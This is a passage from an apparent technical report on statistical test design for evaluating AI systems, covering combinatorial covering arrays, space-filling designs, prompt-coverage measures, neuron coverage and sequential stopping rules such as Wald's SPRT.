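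NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. It recommends covering all combinations of four to six values for very strong assurance, but notes that even this cannot guarantee finding every defect. The evidence is also biased, because it comes from failures that someone noticed and described well enough to reproduce. A failure that needs eight conditions occurs rarely and is hard to describe, so it is less likely to be in the records.

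A plausible reason for the rule is that an ordinary program fails when it reaches faulty code, and few faults lie behind more than a handful of "if" statements, each of which adds a condition. A neural network has no such branches for language or scan quality, and many small influences can combine to change its answer. Kuhn and colleagues also limit their conclusion to software whose variables take a few discrete values and whose behavior doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. That limit may exclude ten-question conversations and agents' work with tools, since both are sequences of events.

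Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the rule holds for learned systems. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on four image tasks and one language task, applying up to four changes to each input, such as blur and brightness for images or typos and synonyms for text. They trained a statistical model on the results for one and two changes, then used it to predict the share of inputs the classifier would get right under three or four. The aggregate error was below 7%, but errors were larger, up to 11 points, when all three changes were in the upper half of their range.

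This result is encouraging for estimating average accuracy from simple tests. It is less useful for finding failures, because a prediction of 80% accuracy can be correct without identifying any of the inputs the classifier gets wrong. The classifiers were also small and specialized, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models.

### The Pentagon's objection

In its July 2013 memorandum, DOT&E had a second reason for caution about covering arrays, besides their low power for characterization. Gilmore accepted them for finding problem cases in software, where the same input always gives the same result. One failed trial then proves that a fault exists, and one passed trial rules out a fault for that input, so power has no meaning and the design's strength t is the natural measure. But he did not recommend problem-hunting designs for operational tests of systems with random responses.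 This advice directly follows his warning about plans made up of only the most stressful cases, so it is not certain that he also meant covering arrays.

Low power is a problem for the six-run array because a model with an average and seven main effects has eight unknowns, and six runs cannot determine all eight, however many trials the developer makes in each. A developer who wanted to know how much Portuguese raises the failure rate would need a different design.

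Finding failures, however, is a different goal from measuring effects. Before release, the developer may only want to know whether any pair of conditions makes the assistant fail, and can measure the size of the effect later. Suppose run 6 fails consistently and the other five runs pass. If a single pair is responsible, it must be one of the six pairs, out of 21 in that run, that appear in no other run. One of these is Portuguese with a poor scan. The developer can then repeat run 6 with one factor reversed at a time. If the failure disappears only when the question is in English or the document is digital text, the combination of Portuguese and a poor scan is the cause, and a small factorial design can measure their interaction.

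This answers the complaint about power, but randomness is still a problem. If Portuguese questions about poor scans fail 30% of the time, one trial of run 6 will probably pass, while nine trials have a 96% chance of showing at least one failure. But if everything else fails 2% of the time, nine trials of each of the six runs have a 66% chance of producing at least one ordinary failure even with no bad combination. The developer therefore has to look for a run that fails much more often than the others, and detecting that difference again requires power.

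The two goals are also less opposed than the memorandum suggests. One 12-run array that covers every combination of levels for any three factors is a Plackett–Burman design, which engineers have used for screening since the 1940s. Its factors are uncorrelated, so the developer can estimate all seven main effects from the same trials, although each estimate also includes parts of several two-factor interactions.

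Defense policy has since become more favorable to combinatorial testing. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on testing AI lists it among the scientific advances that testers should draw on, although the manual excludes generative AI.

### Reordering answers at Virginia Tech

DOT&E has also helped fund research that applies the method to language models. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Virginia Tech, examined whether a model changes its answer to a multiple-choice question when the options are reordered. Four options have 24 possible orders. The study used a sequence covering array, a relative of the designs above in which every three options appear in every possible order. Six orders, each containing four ordered triples, are enough to cover all 24 ordered triples.

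They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo questions from eight subjects of a standard knowledge benchmark, first in the original order and then in the six other orders. The model changed its answer at least once on 21% of marketing questions and 98% of algebra questions. Marketing was its best subject, with 88% correct in the original order, so a high score did not rule out sensitivity to order.

For four subjects, the study also tested all 23 alternative orders. The array's six orders found 78% to 100% of the questions on which the full set produced a change. That is a good result for about a quarter of the work, but the study did not compare them with six random orders, so it cannot show how much of the success came from the array.

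Chandrasekaran and colleagues also found that the model sometimes gave different answers to the same question in the same order. Some of the changes would therefore have occurred without any reordering, and 23 attempts gave the model nearly four times as many chances to change at random as six did. They suggest that arrays for language models should include each combination several times, but they don't specify how many. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now an old model, but the same question applies to newer models that sample their answers at random.

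### A complete library of 400 combinations

Measuring how many failures a reduced test misses requires running the complete test. Wan and Wang (2026) did this in *M3-Test* for models that answer questions about images. They took 1,500 questions and applied five kinds of change to the image (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) and five to the text (typos, neighboring-key errors, character confusions like those scanning software makes, spacing or punctuation, and capital letters). Each change had four strengths, so each question had 20 altered images and 20 altered texts, which combine into 400 image-text pairs.

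Four open models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters answered every version, producing 2.6 million responses. A small language model graded any answer that did not match a reference exactly. The combined tests reused the altered images and texts from the single-change tests, so a failure in a combination could not come from a different draw of the blur or the typos.

The main result is that models failed under some combinations of changes on questions they had answered correctly in the original form and under all 40 single changes. Testing one change at a time would have missed these failures. Qwen2.5-VL failed at least one combination on 29% of its 540 such questions, and Qwen3-VL on 26% of its 658. The rate was 21% for LLaVA and 61% for BLIP-2, though BLIP-2 had only 145 such questions.

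Yet the two Qwen models failed in only about 0.5% and 0.4% of the combined tests. Both sets of figures can be true because the failures were concentrated in some of the questions, with each affected question failing in about seven of its 400 combinations on average. If the same number of failures had been spread at random, more than 80% of the questions would have had at least one. The failure rate across all tests is closer to what a user would experience if all combinations were equally common, since a user meets one combination at a time. The share of questions with at least one failure matters more to someone who has to rule out any failure on a particular question, but it depends on the size of the library. With three kinds of image change and three of text change instead of five of each, that share fell to about 16% and 15%.

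Random variation explains little of this. Wan and Wang reran every combined failure of the Qwen models and reproduced about 90% of them, while fewer than 1% of matched passing cases failed on the rerun. Grading errors were more common. They reviewed 71 failures on questions that had failed only once, where a single grading mistake would matter most, and judged 57 to be valid.

Wan and Wang then compared methods for choosing 25 combined tests per question. The table shows the share of affected questions that each method found.

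| Order of testing | BLIP-2 | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46% | 40% | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array, average of 64 arrays | 51% | 55% | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 61% | 68% | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from the other three models | 66% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays did 6 to 15 points better than random choice but worse than simply starting with the strongest changes. Even the best of the 64 arrays did worse than this strongest-first rule for every model. Each array had four factors: the kind of image change, its strength, the kind of text change and its strength. The arrays and the rule both start from the same 25 pairings of an image change with a text change, but the arrays spread those pairings over all four strengths, including mild ones that seldom cause failures.

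The arrays also covered every pair of levels, as promised, but that guarantee is narrow. A particular failure might need blur at strength 2 together with character confusions at strength 3, which is a combination of four levels that pairwise coverage does not require. If the tester had defined the factors as "which of 20 images" and "which of 20 texts", covering every pair would have meant running all 400 combinations. Two evaluators could therefore both report 100% pairwise coverage of the same library, one after 25 tests and the other after 400.

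Testing only the strongest changes misses some failures. Of the questions that also passed all 25 maximum-strength combinations, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL failed elsewhere in the library. The tests at each strength altered different letters, so a milder version could damage a word that the strongest version left unchanged.

The learned order ranked the 400 combinations by how often they had caused other models to fail on images not used in the test. Testing in this order found about 70% of affected Qwen questions within ten tests, compared with about 30% for the strongest-first rule. The ranking requires old results, and building it from nothing took 327,000 to 420,000 queries to the other models, while testing 300 questions on a new model took 10,000 to 13,000. The learned order therefore suits a developer who tests one version after another and keeps the full results. Each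 new version still needs testing. Of 385 questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly in every condition, the newer and more accurate Qwen3-VL failed 20% in at least one.

These percentages should not be applied to frontier models. The four models were small and answered only 41% to 76% of the unaltered questions correctly. All the tasks required short answers about images, and Wan and Wang excluded datasets that require reading text in the picture, as the document assistant does with a scan. A larger model might fail on far fewer combinations, or on different ones. The ranking might also transfer less well when the changes are more than surface noise, since manipulative wording affected models in opposite ways in An and colleagues' experiment.

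The comparison of methods is more useful, within limits. When conditions have a natural order of severity, an evaluator should check a covering array against the strongest-first rule before relying on it. Factors such as language or the presence of an answer have no such order, and the alternative to a covering array is often a random or convenient selection. The study combined only one image change with one text change, so it cannot show whether failures that need four or more conditions are rare in learned systems.

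### Comparing a test set with real use

Coverage of all possible combinations can be the wrong target if many of them never occur. Set-difference coverage compares two collections of data directly. If O is a log of real questions and T is the test set, it is the share of combinations in the log that the test set lacks:

SDCCᵗ(O, T) = |Oᵗ \ Tᵗ| / |Oᵗ|

The backslash means "in the first set but not in the second", so 0 is the best score. Researchers have mostly used the measure to compare test data with training data, and *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) applies it to choosing training data. Outsiders usually can't see a frontier model's training data, so a log of real use is a more practical comparison.

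The measure is valuable only if models do worse on combinations that are missing from the other set. In *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) counted combinations of active and inactive neurons inside a network, but critics argued that such coverage did not track errors on natural inputs. Cody and colleagues replied with an experiment on combinations of data features. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits, tested it on rotated ones, and described each image by four features, including the digit and how much ink it had. Among digits rotated by 30 degrees, the network got 76% right when every pair of an image's features had appeared in training and 51% when at least one pair had not. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%.

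The gap is large, but it depended on the choice of features. Coverage had no relation to error without the fourth feature, which came from a separate network that grouped images by appearance. The direction of the comparison also mattered. As rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, but the share of test combinations missing from training stayed between 5% and 10%. Only the reverse measure, the share of training combinations missing from the test, rose steadily.

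Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, extended the work to six public datasets and found that the measure's usefulness varied greatly between them. They used the reverse measure to compare the cases that each classifier got right with those it got wrong. The wrong answers were usually the smaller group, and a smaller group lacks more of the training combinations simply because of its size. The two groups scored about the same in only one setting, where the classifier was right 48% of the time, so the groups were nearly equal in size. Some of the apparent link between coverage and error may therefore be an effect of group size.

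An evaluator should therefore treat set-difference coverage as a list of gaps to investigate, not as a forecast of the failure rate. Suppose the document assistant's developer used a one-at-a-time suite of eight runs, the ordinary case plus one run for each factor. The suite covers 63 of the 84 pairs of levels and misses the 21 in which both factors are at plus. If a month of real questions contains all 63 covered pairs and 18 of the 21 missed pairs, the set difference is 18/81, or 22%.

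That figure gives a pair that occurred once the same weight as one that occurred a thousand times. The developer can also calculate the share of real questions that contain at least one untested pair. This share is 58%, using the usage shares given earlier and assuming that the seven conditions occur independently. The six-run array would reduce both figures to zero with two fewer runs.

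## Space-filling designs for continuous and high-dimensional conditions

Factorial designs and covering arrays both need a short list of levels for each factor. Some conditions have no natural list. For example, a document can have any number of pages, and the answer can be anywhere in it. The document assistant's developer avoided this problem by fixing length at 10 to 20 pages. If the developer now wants to know how the assistant handles documents of up to 100 pages, testing two lengths would not show where performance starts to fall. A space-filling design spreads runs evenly over the space of possible conditions. It doesn't assume a form for the response, so it suits a tester who doesn't know where performance will change.

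### Building a Latin hypercube and a maximin design

Random choice is a poor way to spread runs out. The textbook chapter *Space-filling Design* shows that even ten random points in a square usually leave some points nearly touching and large areas empty. A Latin hypercube prevents this for each factor separately. For five runs and two factors, document length and the position of the answer in the document, the developer would:

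1. divide each factor's range into five equal intervals, one per run
2. write the interval numbers 1 to 5 in random order for each factor
3. combine the first number in each list to make run 1, the second to make run 2, and so on
4. take a random value inside each chosen interval, or its midpoint.

As a formula, with each factor rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

xᵢⱼ = (πᵢⱼ − 1 + uᵢⱼ) / n

Here n is the number of runs, πᵢⱼ is the interval number for factor j in run i, and uᵢⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1 (0.5 gives the midpoint). The table shows one result, sorted by length.

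| Run | Document length | Position of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 pages | 30% of the way through |
| 2 | 30 pages | 90% |
| 3 | 50 pages | 50% |
| 4 | 70 pages | 10% |
| 5 | 90 pages | 70% |

Each range is divided into five equal parts, and each part contains exactly one run. If position does not matter, the developer has still tested five different lengths. A factorial design with three lengths and three positions takes nine runs to test three lengths, while a Latin hypercube with nine runs tests nine lengths.

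The shuffle can still leave document length and answer position correlated. If both lists came out in the order 1 to 5, longer documents would always have later answers, and the developer could not separate the two effects, just as the Navy could not separate altitude from range. With five runs, the chance of a perfect diagonal in either direction is 1 in 60, and weaker correlations are more common.

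In a maximin design, the tester chooses the runs so that the two closest ones are as far apart as possible. A simple program starts with random runs, then repeatedly moves one to a random place and keeps the move only if the smallest distance has grown, thousands of times over. For five runs in a square, the best design is the four corners and the center. It tests only three values of each factor, and four of its five runs are at the extremes of both. According to *Space-filling Design*, this concentration at the edges increases with the number of factors. A common compromise is to generate many Latin hypercubes and keep the one whose closest runs are farthest apart.

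### Measuring how evenly the runs are spread

The **covering radius** is the largest distance from any point in the space to its nearest run. If it is small, every condition is close to a tested one.

**Discrepancy** compares the share of runs in a region with the region's share of the space. The usual version, star discrepancy, considers every rectangular box that starts at the lowest value of all factors, and takes the largest difference it can find:

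D* = max | (runs in the box) / n − volume of the box |

The table compares three five-run designs, with both factors rescaled to the range 0 to 1. A good design has a large minimum distance between runs, a small covering radius and a small discrepancy.

| Design | Smallest distance between runs | Covering radius | Star discrepancy | Different values per factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin hypercube in the table above | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 5 |
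| Latin hypercube on the diagonal | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 5 |
| Corners and center (maximin) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 3 |

The maximin design keeps its runs farthest apart, but it leaves the middle of each edge far from any run, so the first Latin hypercube has smaller gaps. The maximin design also has the worst discrepancy, because a box that stops just short of the upper edges fills almost the whole space but contains only two of the five runs. An evaluator who reports that a test set is evenly spread should therefore say which measure they used.

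### Why these designs came from simulation

Statisticians developed space-filling designs for computer simulations that always give the same output for the same input. Repeating a run adds no information, so the tester uses each run to try a new condition. JMP's *Overview of Space-Filling Designs* (2026), a guide from a statistical software maker, explains that testers try to reduce the variance of predictions in a noisy experiment, but that a deterministic experiment has no variance, only bias, which is the gap between the fitted approximation and the true function. Spreading out the runs limits the size of that gap.

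Defense testers use space-filling designs to validate simulations that supplement live tests. They may be able to afford a few dozen missile shots but thousands of simulated ones. They can run the simulation under widely spread conditions, fit a fast approximation to its output, and compare the approximation's predictions with the live shots. The spread also helps them find regions where the simulation behaves implausibly. Designs with repeated runs usually suit the live tests better, because live shots vary by chance.

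Language models have both kinds of error. Because answers and questions both vary, one pass or fail at each of 400 spread-out points gives little information about any single point. The developer can still estimate how the failure rate changes with length by fitting a smooth curve, which combines information from neighboring points, but only if the rate changes smoothly.

### What happens with ten factors

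Suppose an evaluator has ten numeric factors and 50 runs. A Latin hypercube divides each factor's range into 50 equal intervals and places one run in each, so the runs are evenly spread along every factor. But halving each range divides the whole space into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, and 50 runs can reach less than 5% of them. A cube with one-fiftieth of the space's volume, each run's equal share, would span 68% of every factor's range. Most of the space is also near an edge, with 65% of it within 5% of the end of some factor's range, compared with 19% when there are two factors.

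The empty cells matter less when only a few conditions must combine to cause a failure. On average, the same 50 runs include about 96% of the combinations of upper and lower halves for any four factors, and about 80% for any five. They would therefore reach most regions defined by a few conditions, though they miss most regions defined by all ten.

*Space-filling Design* notes that choosing a Latin hypercube over random points may make little practical difference when there are many factors and few runs. Random points can even be better for fitting a Gaussian process, a flexible model that predicts each point from its neighbors. To fit one, the analyst must estimate how quickly the response changes with distance, which is hard to do at short distances if the design keeps all its runs far apart.

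### Numbers, categories and free text

An evaluator can use numeric conditions of a language model test directly as factors, such as the number of retrieved passages or the context length (how much text the model receives at once). Context length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it ranges from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens, spacing the runs evenly puts 90% of them above 100,000, while spacing them evenly on a logarithmic scale puts a third between 1,000 and 10,000. The evaluator can also match the spacing to expected use, so that a value of 0.5 in the design corresponds to the median length of the company's documents.

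Categories such as language have no intermediate values and no natural distances between them. One design adapted to them is the sliced Latin hypercube, which spreads the runs evenly both within each category and across the combined set. With 40 runs and four combinations of language and readability, each combination would get ten runs spread across length and position. With dozens of combinations, each would get too few runs. A covering array could then provide the combinations of categories, and a Latin hypercube could provide the numeric values.

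Free text is harder because it has neither levels nor a scale. The usual solution is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The evaluator can then measure distances between prompts but cannot convert an arbitrary point back into text, so the practical method is to choose prompts from an existing pool. Greedy k-center starts with one prompt and repeatedly adds the prompt whose distance to its nearest chosen prompt is largest. The resulting set's covering radius over the pool is at most twice the smallest possible for the same number of prompts.

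Another way is to describe prompts by a few named features. In *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026), a method for improving system prompts, a language model proposes relevant features and rates each prompt on them from 0 to 1. The method can then pick a target set of ratings and have the model write a prompt to match, but the match is imperfect. An evaluator using this idea would therefore need to rate each finished prompt and calculate coverage from those ratings rather than the targets.

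### Do distances between texts match differences in behavior?

A test set spread evenly by meaning may still be uneven in other ways that matter. "Does the travel policy cover spouses?" and "Since the travel policy covers spouses, what is their meal limit?" are close in topic, but if the policy doesn't cover spouses, only the second contains a false premise.

In a small preliminary experiment for *Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models via Collaborative Filtering*, Zhong, Yi and Ye (2025) grouped similar benchmark questions, tested the question nearest the center of each group, and used its result for the whole group. The average error in the predicted scores was 0.210 when they grouped questions by meaning and 0.035 when they grouped them by which earlier models had answered them correctly. Questions with similar meanings can evidently differ a great deal in difficulty.

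A much larger experiment gave text embeddings a better result. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, collected 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks and the results of 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then tried to reproduce each model's score on the full collection from 70 to 200 prompts. Their preferred method, facility location, chooses the set A that maximizes

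f(A) = Σᵢ maxⱼ∈A wᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the similarity between prompt i in the full collection and prompt j in the chosen set. It therefore makes the average prompt similar to some chosen prompt, while k-center tries to keep even the most isolated prompt close to one. The table shows the average relative error in the models' scores, both overall and separately for five capabilities such as coding and mathematics.

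| Method | Overall, 80 prompts | Overall, 200 prompts | By capability, 80 prompts | By capability, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.4% | 7.9% | 21.3% | 17.4% |
| k-center on text embeddings | 13.9% | 10.6% | 29.0% | 15.0% |
| Facility location on text embeddings | 5.0% | 5.3% | 14.1% | 11.3% |

Choosing prompts by k-center, which aims for a small covering radius, gave worse estimates of the overall score than choosing them at random. This is probably because k-center tends to select unusual prompts, which then count as much in the average as typical ones. That is a flaw when estimating an average, but it could help in finding neglected cases. An evaluator who wants to do both can choose prompts by k-center and weight each one by the number of prompts it represents.

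Yao and colleagues helped facility location by tuning one of its settings on other models' results and by setting the similarity between prompts from different benchmarks to zero, which stopped the selection from concentrating on one benchmark. Facility location still beat random choice without the similarity restriction. The larger limit is that subsets were judged by how well they reproduced the full collection's scores. A subset that does this perfectly also reproduces the collection's gaps, so these results do not show that the chosen prompts cover real use.

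In this experiment, distances based on past results did worse than distances based on text, the opposite of what Zhong and colleagues found. With 80 prompts, facility location had an overall error of 14.1% when it used past results. Yao and colleagues attribute the worse performance to having only 18 models, because the similarities changed considerably depending on which models they included. The two methods also processed past results differently. Past behavior is probably the better guide when many comparable models have already taken the test, but it can't be used for a new set of prompts.

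A subset of prompts can also rank models much as the full benchmark does without being spread across it, so a high correlation between rankings is not evidence of coverage. In *Consistent and Distinctive*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) aimed to select a diverse subset of prompts from each of four benchmarks. The subsets ranked 66 models almost as the full benchmarks did, with an average correlation of about 0.97. But the paper's written rule links prompts that are far apart and then selects prompts with no links between them, which would produce a set of similar prompts. Elsewhere, the paper describes the reverse. If the software followed the written rule, the subsets preserved the rankings even though the selection favored similar prompts.

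Spread is more clearly useful when the goal is to find different kinds of failure. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) compares two automated searches, one that concentrates on regions with many failures and one that also rewards variety. In all five systems tested, the search that rewarded variety found fewer failures but more types of failure. Finding more types is usually more useful to a developer who will fix each type once.

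### Auditing existing benchmarks

Evaluators can also use embeddings to look for gaps in existing test sets. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) grouped the prompts of several safety benchmarks and found six clusters of harm. The benchmarks emphasized different harms, such as privacy in one and self-harm in another, so a developer who used only one benchmark could miss a whole category. The method cannot reveal a harm that all of the benchmarks omit, so the comparison should also include prompts from real use.

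In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) grouped questions by model behavior instead of meaning, treating two questions as similar when a model assigned similar probabilities to their possible answers. For 19 benchmarks and 36 models, they measured how evenly each model's performance was distributed across the groups. When they removed questions from overrepresented groups, accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but often shifted significantly on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark. The PubMedQA score thus depended partly on how many questions of each kind its creators happened to include. The measure describes balance within a benchmark, so a benchmark that leaves out an entire subject can still score well on this measure.

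Ordinary embeddings also lose the difference between a general request and a specific one. *PROMPT2BOX* (2026) represents each prompt as a box instead of a point, so the box for a specific request can lie inside the box for a more general one. These boxes predicted the scores of neighboring prompts better than ordinary embeddings did. This suggests that some of the mismatch between distance and behavior comes from the kind of embedding, and that evaluators should check their conclusions with more than one kind.

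### When results apply between tested points

An evaluator can use the covering radius to bound the failure rate at untested points. If the failure rate changes by at most L per unit of distance and the covering radius is r, the rate at any untested point differs from the rate at its nearest run by at most L × r. In the five-run Latin hypercube, r is 0.38. If the failure rate changes by at most 20 percentage points per unit of distance in any direction, where one unit is the full range of a factor, the difference is at most 7.6 points, plus the chance error in the measured rate. With ten factors, no set of 50 runs can have a covering radius below about 0.6, so the same assumption would allow a difference of more than 12 points.

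L is hard to know, and no finite limit applies if the failure rate jumps, as it might in the earlier example of software that cuts off long documents. In *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the Pentagon's research and engineering office makes this objection to testing learned systems in general. It says that comprehensive testing of a system with very many possible states is feasible only if testers can describe its performance well enough to interpolate, but that machine learning systems often respond chaotically to small changes in input, and no underlying theory predicts when. The office therefore wants testing to continue after a system enters service.

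The objection is strongest for single answers. One misspelled letter can change a language model's output. Failure rates across many questions can be much steadier, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel, as they did when Li and colleagues added a sentence about urgency to medical questions. Tests at 40 and 80 pages may therefore give an evaluator good grounds for estimating the failure rate on 60-page documents, even if they give no basis for predicting the answer to a particular question.

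A failure rate estimated for an untested condition needs support from tested conditions on both sides of it, with the other factors inside their tested ranges. The developer should also place runs on both sides of any known threshold, such as the length at which the software starts to shorten documents. The best check, as with a fractional factorial, is to predict the failure rates of some untested conditions, preferably those farthest from any run, and then test them. An inaccurate prediction shows that the smooth curve is wrong, though a few accurate ones do not rule out a narrow region of failure.

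Interpolating between embeddings is harder to justify than interpolating between document lengths. A 60-page document falls between one of 40 pages and one of 80, but there may be no meaningful question halfway between one about travel expenses and one about parental leave. Distance in embedding space is therefore more useful for finding gaps in coverage than for estimating performance within them.

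### Counting active neurons instead of inputs

Some researchers measure a test set's spread inside the model. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that the test set activates. It resembles code coverage in software because a fault that depends on a unit may stay hidden if no test activates that unit.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, examined whether several versions of neuron coverage track the quality of a test set for language models. They started with 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly, then added either slightly altered texts that made the model fail or slightly altered texts that did not. On average, the error-causing texts raised coverage only about 0.3 percentage points more than the harmless ones. The difference should have been much larger if coverage measured the ability to reveal errors. One version counts units whose activation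 goes outside the range seen in training. On GPT-type models, harmless texts raised it by 21.6 points and error-causing texts by 22.1.

Under the simplest version of neuron coverage, at its lowest threshold, the original 5,000 texts already activated 100% of the units in BERT, an early language model. Those texts contained no failures, so a test set can reach complete neuron coverage without revealing any.

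The measures did better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared varied texts with sets made of many near-copies of a few texts, and coverage ranked the sets as expected in 26 of 33 cases. It also ranked sets correctly by their balance of categories in 30 of 33 cases. Using three measures together to guide the generation of new tests raised the share of altered texts that caused the models to make errors from 15.9% to 20.5%, but using the simplest measure alone raised it to only 16.0%.

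The largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters, and the errors came from deliberate attacks, so the figures may not hold for frontier models or ordinary mistakes. Still, the results give evaluators little reason to report neuron coverage as evidence that a test would find failures. Neuron coverage mostly measures how varied the test inputs are, which evaluators can check without access to the model's internals.

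Recognizable concepts may be more useful than individual neurons, because a developer can write new questions for a missing concept but can't tell from an inactive neuron what to ask. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. Across five open models and more than a dozen benchmarks, the method found concepts that belonged within a benchmark's scope but were missing from it. It also rediscovered known weaknesses such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

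## Sequential designs that choose the next test from earlier results

A developer who predicts the failure rate in an untested condition and then tests it is already using earlier results to guide testing. A sequential design sets a rule for using earlier results to decide what to test next or when to stop. Evaluators use such rules to find the important factors before using most of the budget, to stop once the evidence is sufficient, and to run more trials in conditions where performance is uncertain or poor.

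The statistical theory of sequential testing dates from the Second World War, when a Navy captain wanted a rule for ending anti-aircraft gunnery trials early and the statistician Abraham Wald devised one in 1943. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) found that medical researchers now use sequential methods often, while recent defense testing uses them too little. The review also cites George Box's observation that industrial experimenters, unlike farmers, get results quickly enough to plan the next run from the last one. Language models answer in seconds, so their evaluators are even better placed to plan tests this way.

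### Screening first, then adding runs

Suppose the document assistant's developer runs ten trials for each of the design's 32 runs, 320 in all, and only absent answers, poor scans and Portuguese seem to matter. For any three factors, the design includes every combination of levels four times, so these trials already form a full factorial for the three that seem to matter, with 40 trials for each of the eight combinations. The developer can use the rest of the budget to test more languages, more grades of scan or the worst combination again. If the developer is unsure about two interactions that share an estimate, the four extra runs described earlier can separate them.

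The largest apparent effect in a screening experiment is probably due in part to luck. With 320 trials and a 10% failure rate, the standard error of each main effect is 3.4 percentage points. Even if none of the seven factors had any effect, the largest apparent effect would typically be between 5 and 6 points. The developer should therefore use new trials to estimate the size of any effect found in screening. The second stage should also repeat a few first-stage runs, since the provider may have updated the model in the meantime.

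Defense programs spread this process over years. DOT&E's *Scientific Test and Analysis Techniques*, from the test-planning guidebook that the Pentagon replaced in 2024, describes what planners should know at each milestone, a review that a program must pass before its next phase. At the first milestone, planners list provisional factors and plan screening experiments to check them. They also need a preliminary design for the operational test, because targets and test ranges take years to arrange. By the third, the factors and levels should reflect earlier tests, and the plan should explain how. DOT&E's *Design of Experiments* adds that testers should use a designed experiment at every iteration, so that evidence about the operational envelope builds up before the final test.

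When earlier results also count as evidence in the operational evaluation, DOT&E wants the plan to specify which information carries over, how analysts will combine it with the new data, and which tests the operational testers must still run. An outside evaluator could ask the same of an AI developer that wants its internal tests to count toward a release decision.

Practice has lagged behind the guidance. *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* (2023) describes defense testing as still largely serial, with separate evaluation frameworks for developmental and operational tests. Wojton and colleagues give some practical reasons: planners fix the number and conditions of runs early, scoring a test can take longer than the gap before the next one, and the parties may disagree about the scoring. Automated tests of a language model mostly avoid the first two problems, but people can still disagree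 about whether an answer was a failure.

### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, published the rule he had devised during the war, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). The tester names an acceptable failure rate p₀ and an unacceptable one p₁, and after every trial calculates how much better p₁ explains the results than p₀ does. After n trials with f failures, the logarithm of that ratio is

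Λ = f × ln(p₁ / p₀) + (n − f) × ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))

Testing continues until Λ reaches one of two boundaries:

- accept the system if Λ ≤ ln(β / (1 − α))
- reject it if Λ ≥ ln((1 − β) / α).

Here α is the allowed chance of rejecting a system whose failure rate is p₀, and β is the allowed chance of accepting one whose rate is p₁.

Suppose a 5% failure rate is acceptable for the document assistant, a 10% rate is not, and the developer allows a 5% chance of each error. Each failure adds ln 2 = 0.693 to Λ, and each success subtracts 0.054, so it takes about 13 successes to cancel one failure. The boundaries are −2.94 and +2.94. The developer checks Λ after every trial, and the table shows the decision at several of these checks.

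| Trials so far | Accept if failures are at most | Continue if failures are | Reject if failures are at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Not yet possible | 0 to 5 | 6 |
| 55 | 0 | 1 to 7 | 8 |
| 100 | 3 | 4 to 11 | 12 |
| 200 | 10 | 11 to 18 | 19 |
| 300 | 17 | 18 to 25 | 26 |

Wald's approximation puts the test's average length at 159 trials if the true rate is 5% and 128 if it is 10%. The actual averages are slightly higher because Λ usually overshoots the boundary. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 290 trials.

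The saving is smaller when the true rate lies between the two named rates. At 7.2%, Λ tends to move neither up nor down, and more than a quarter of tests would run past 290 trials. A military reliability handbook that Wojton and colleagues cite therefore advises planning for the longest test allowed rather than the expected length.

Stopping early can also leave combinations untested. In the first example, the assistant's failure rate is 2% everywhere except for Portuguese questions about long documents, where it is 30%. If the developer plans 100 trials for each of the four combinations and starts with the 200 in English, the test will usually accept the assistant after about 75 trials, all in English, even though the average failure rate across the four combinations is 9%. Running the trials in random order prevents this mistake, but a test that stops after 55 trials can still cover at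 most 55 of the 128 combinations in the seven-factor design. A developer who cares about coverage should require at least one full pass through the planned runs before the stopping rule can take effect.

### AgentAssay and the cost of regression tests

Early stopping is most attractive when trials are expensive. *AgentAssay* applies the SPRT to regression testing, which checks whether a change to an agent has made it worse. It estimates that a complex run on a frontier model costs $5 to $15, so running 100 trials of each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check. The verdict can be pass, fail or inconclusive, so a lack of evidence does not count as a pass.

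In the paper's worked example, the agent should pass 90% of trials, and a fall to 80% counts as a regression. The test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss. The paper reports that the SPRT needs an average of 52 trials if the agent is unchanged and 34 if it has regressed, but the paper's formula gives about 54 in both cases. That is still about half of what a fixed-size test of the same two rates would need.

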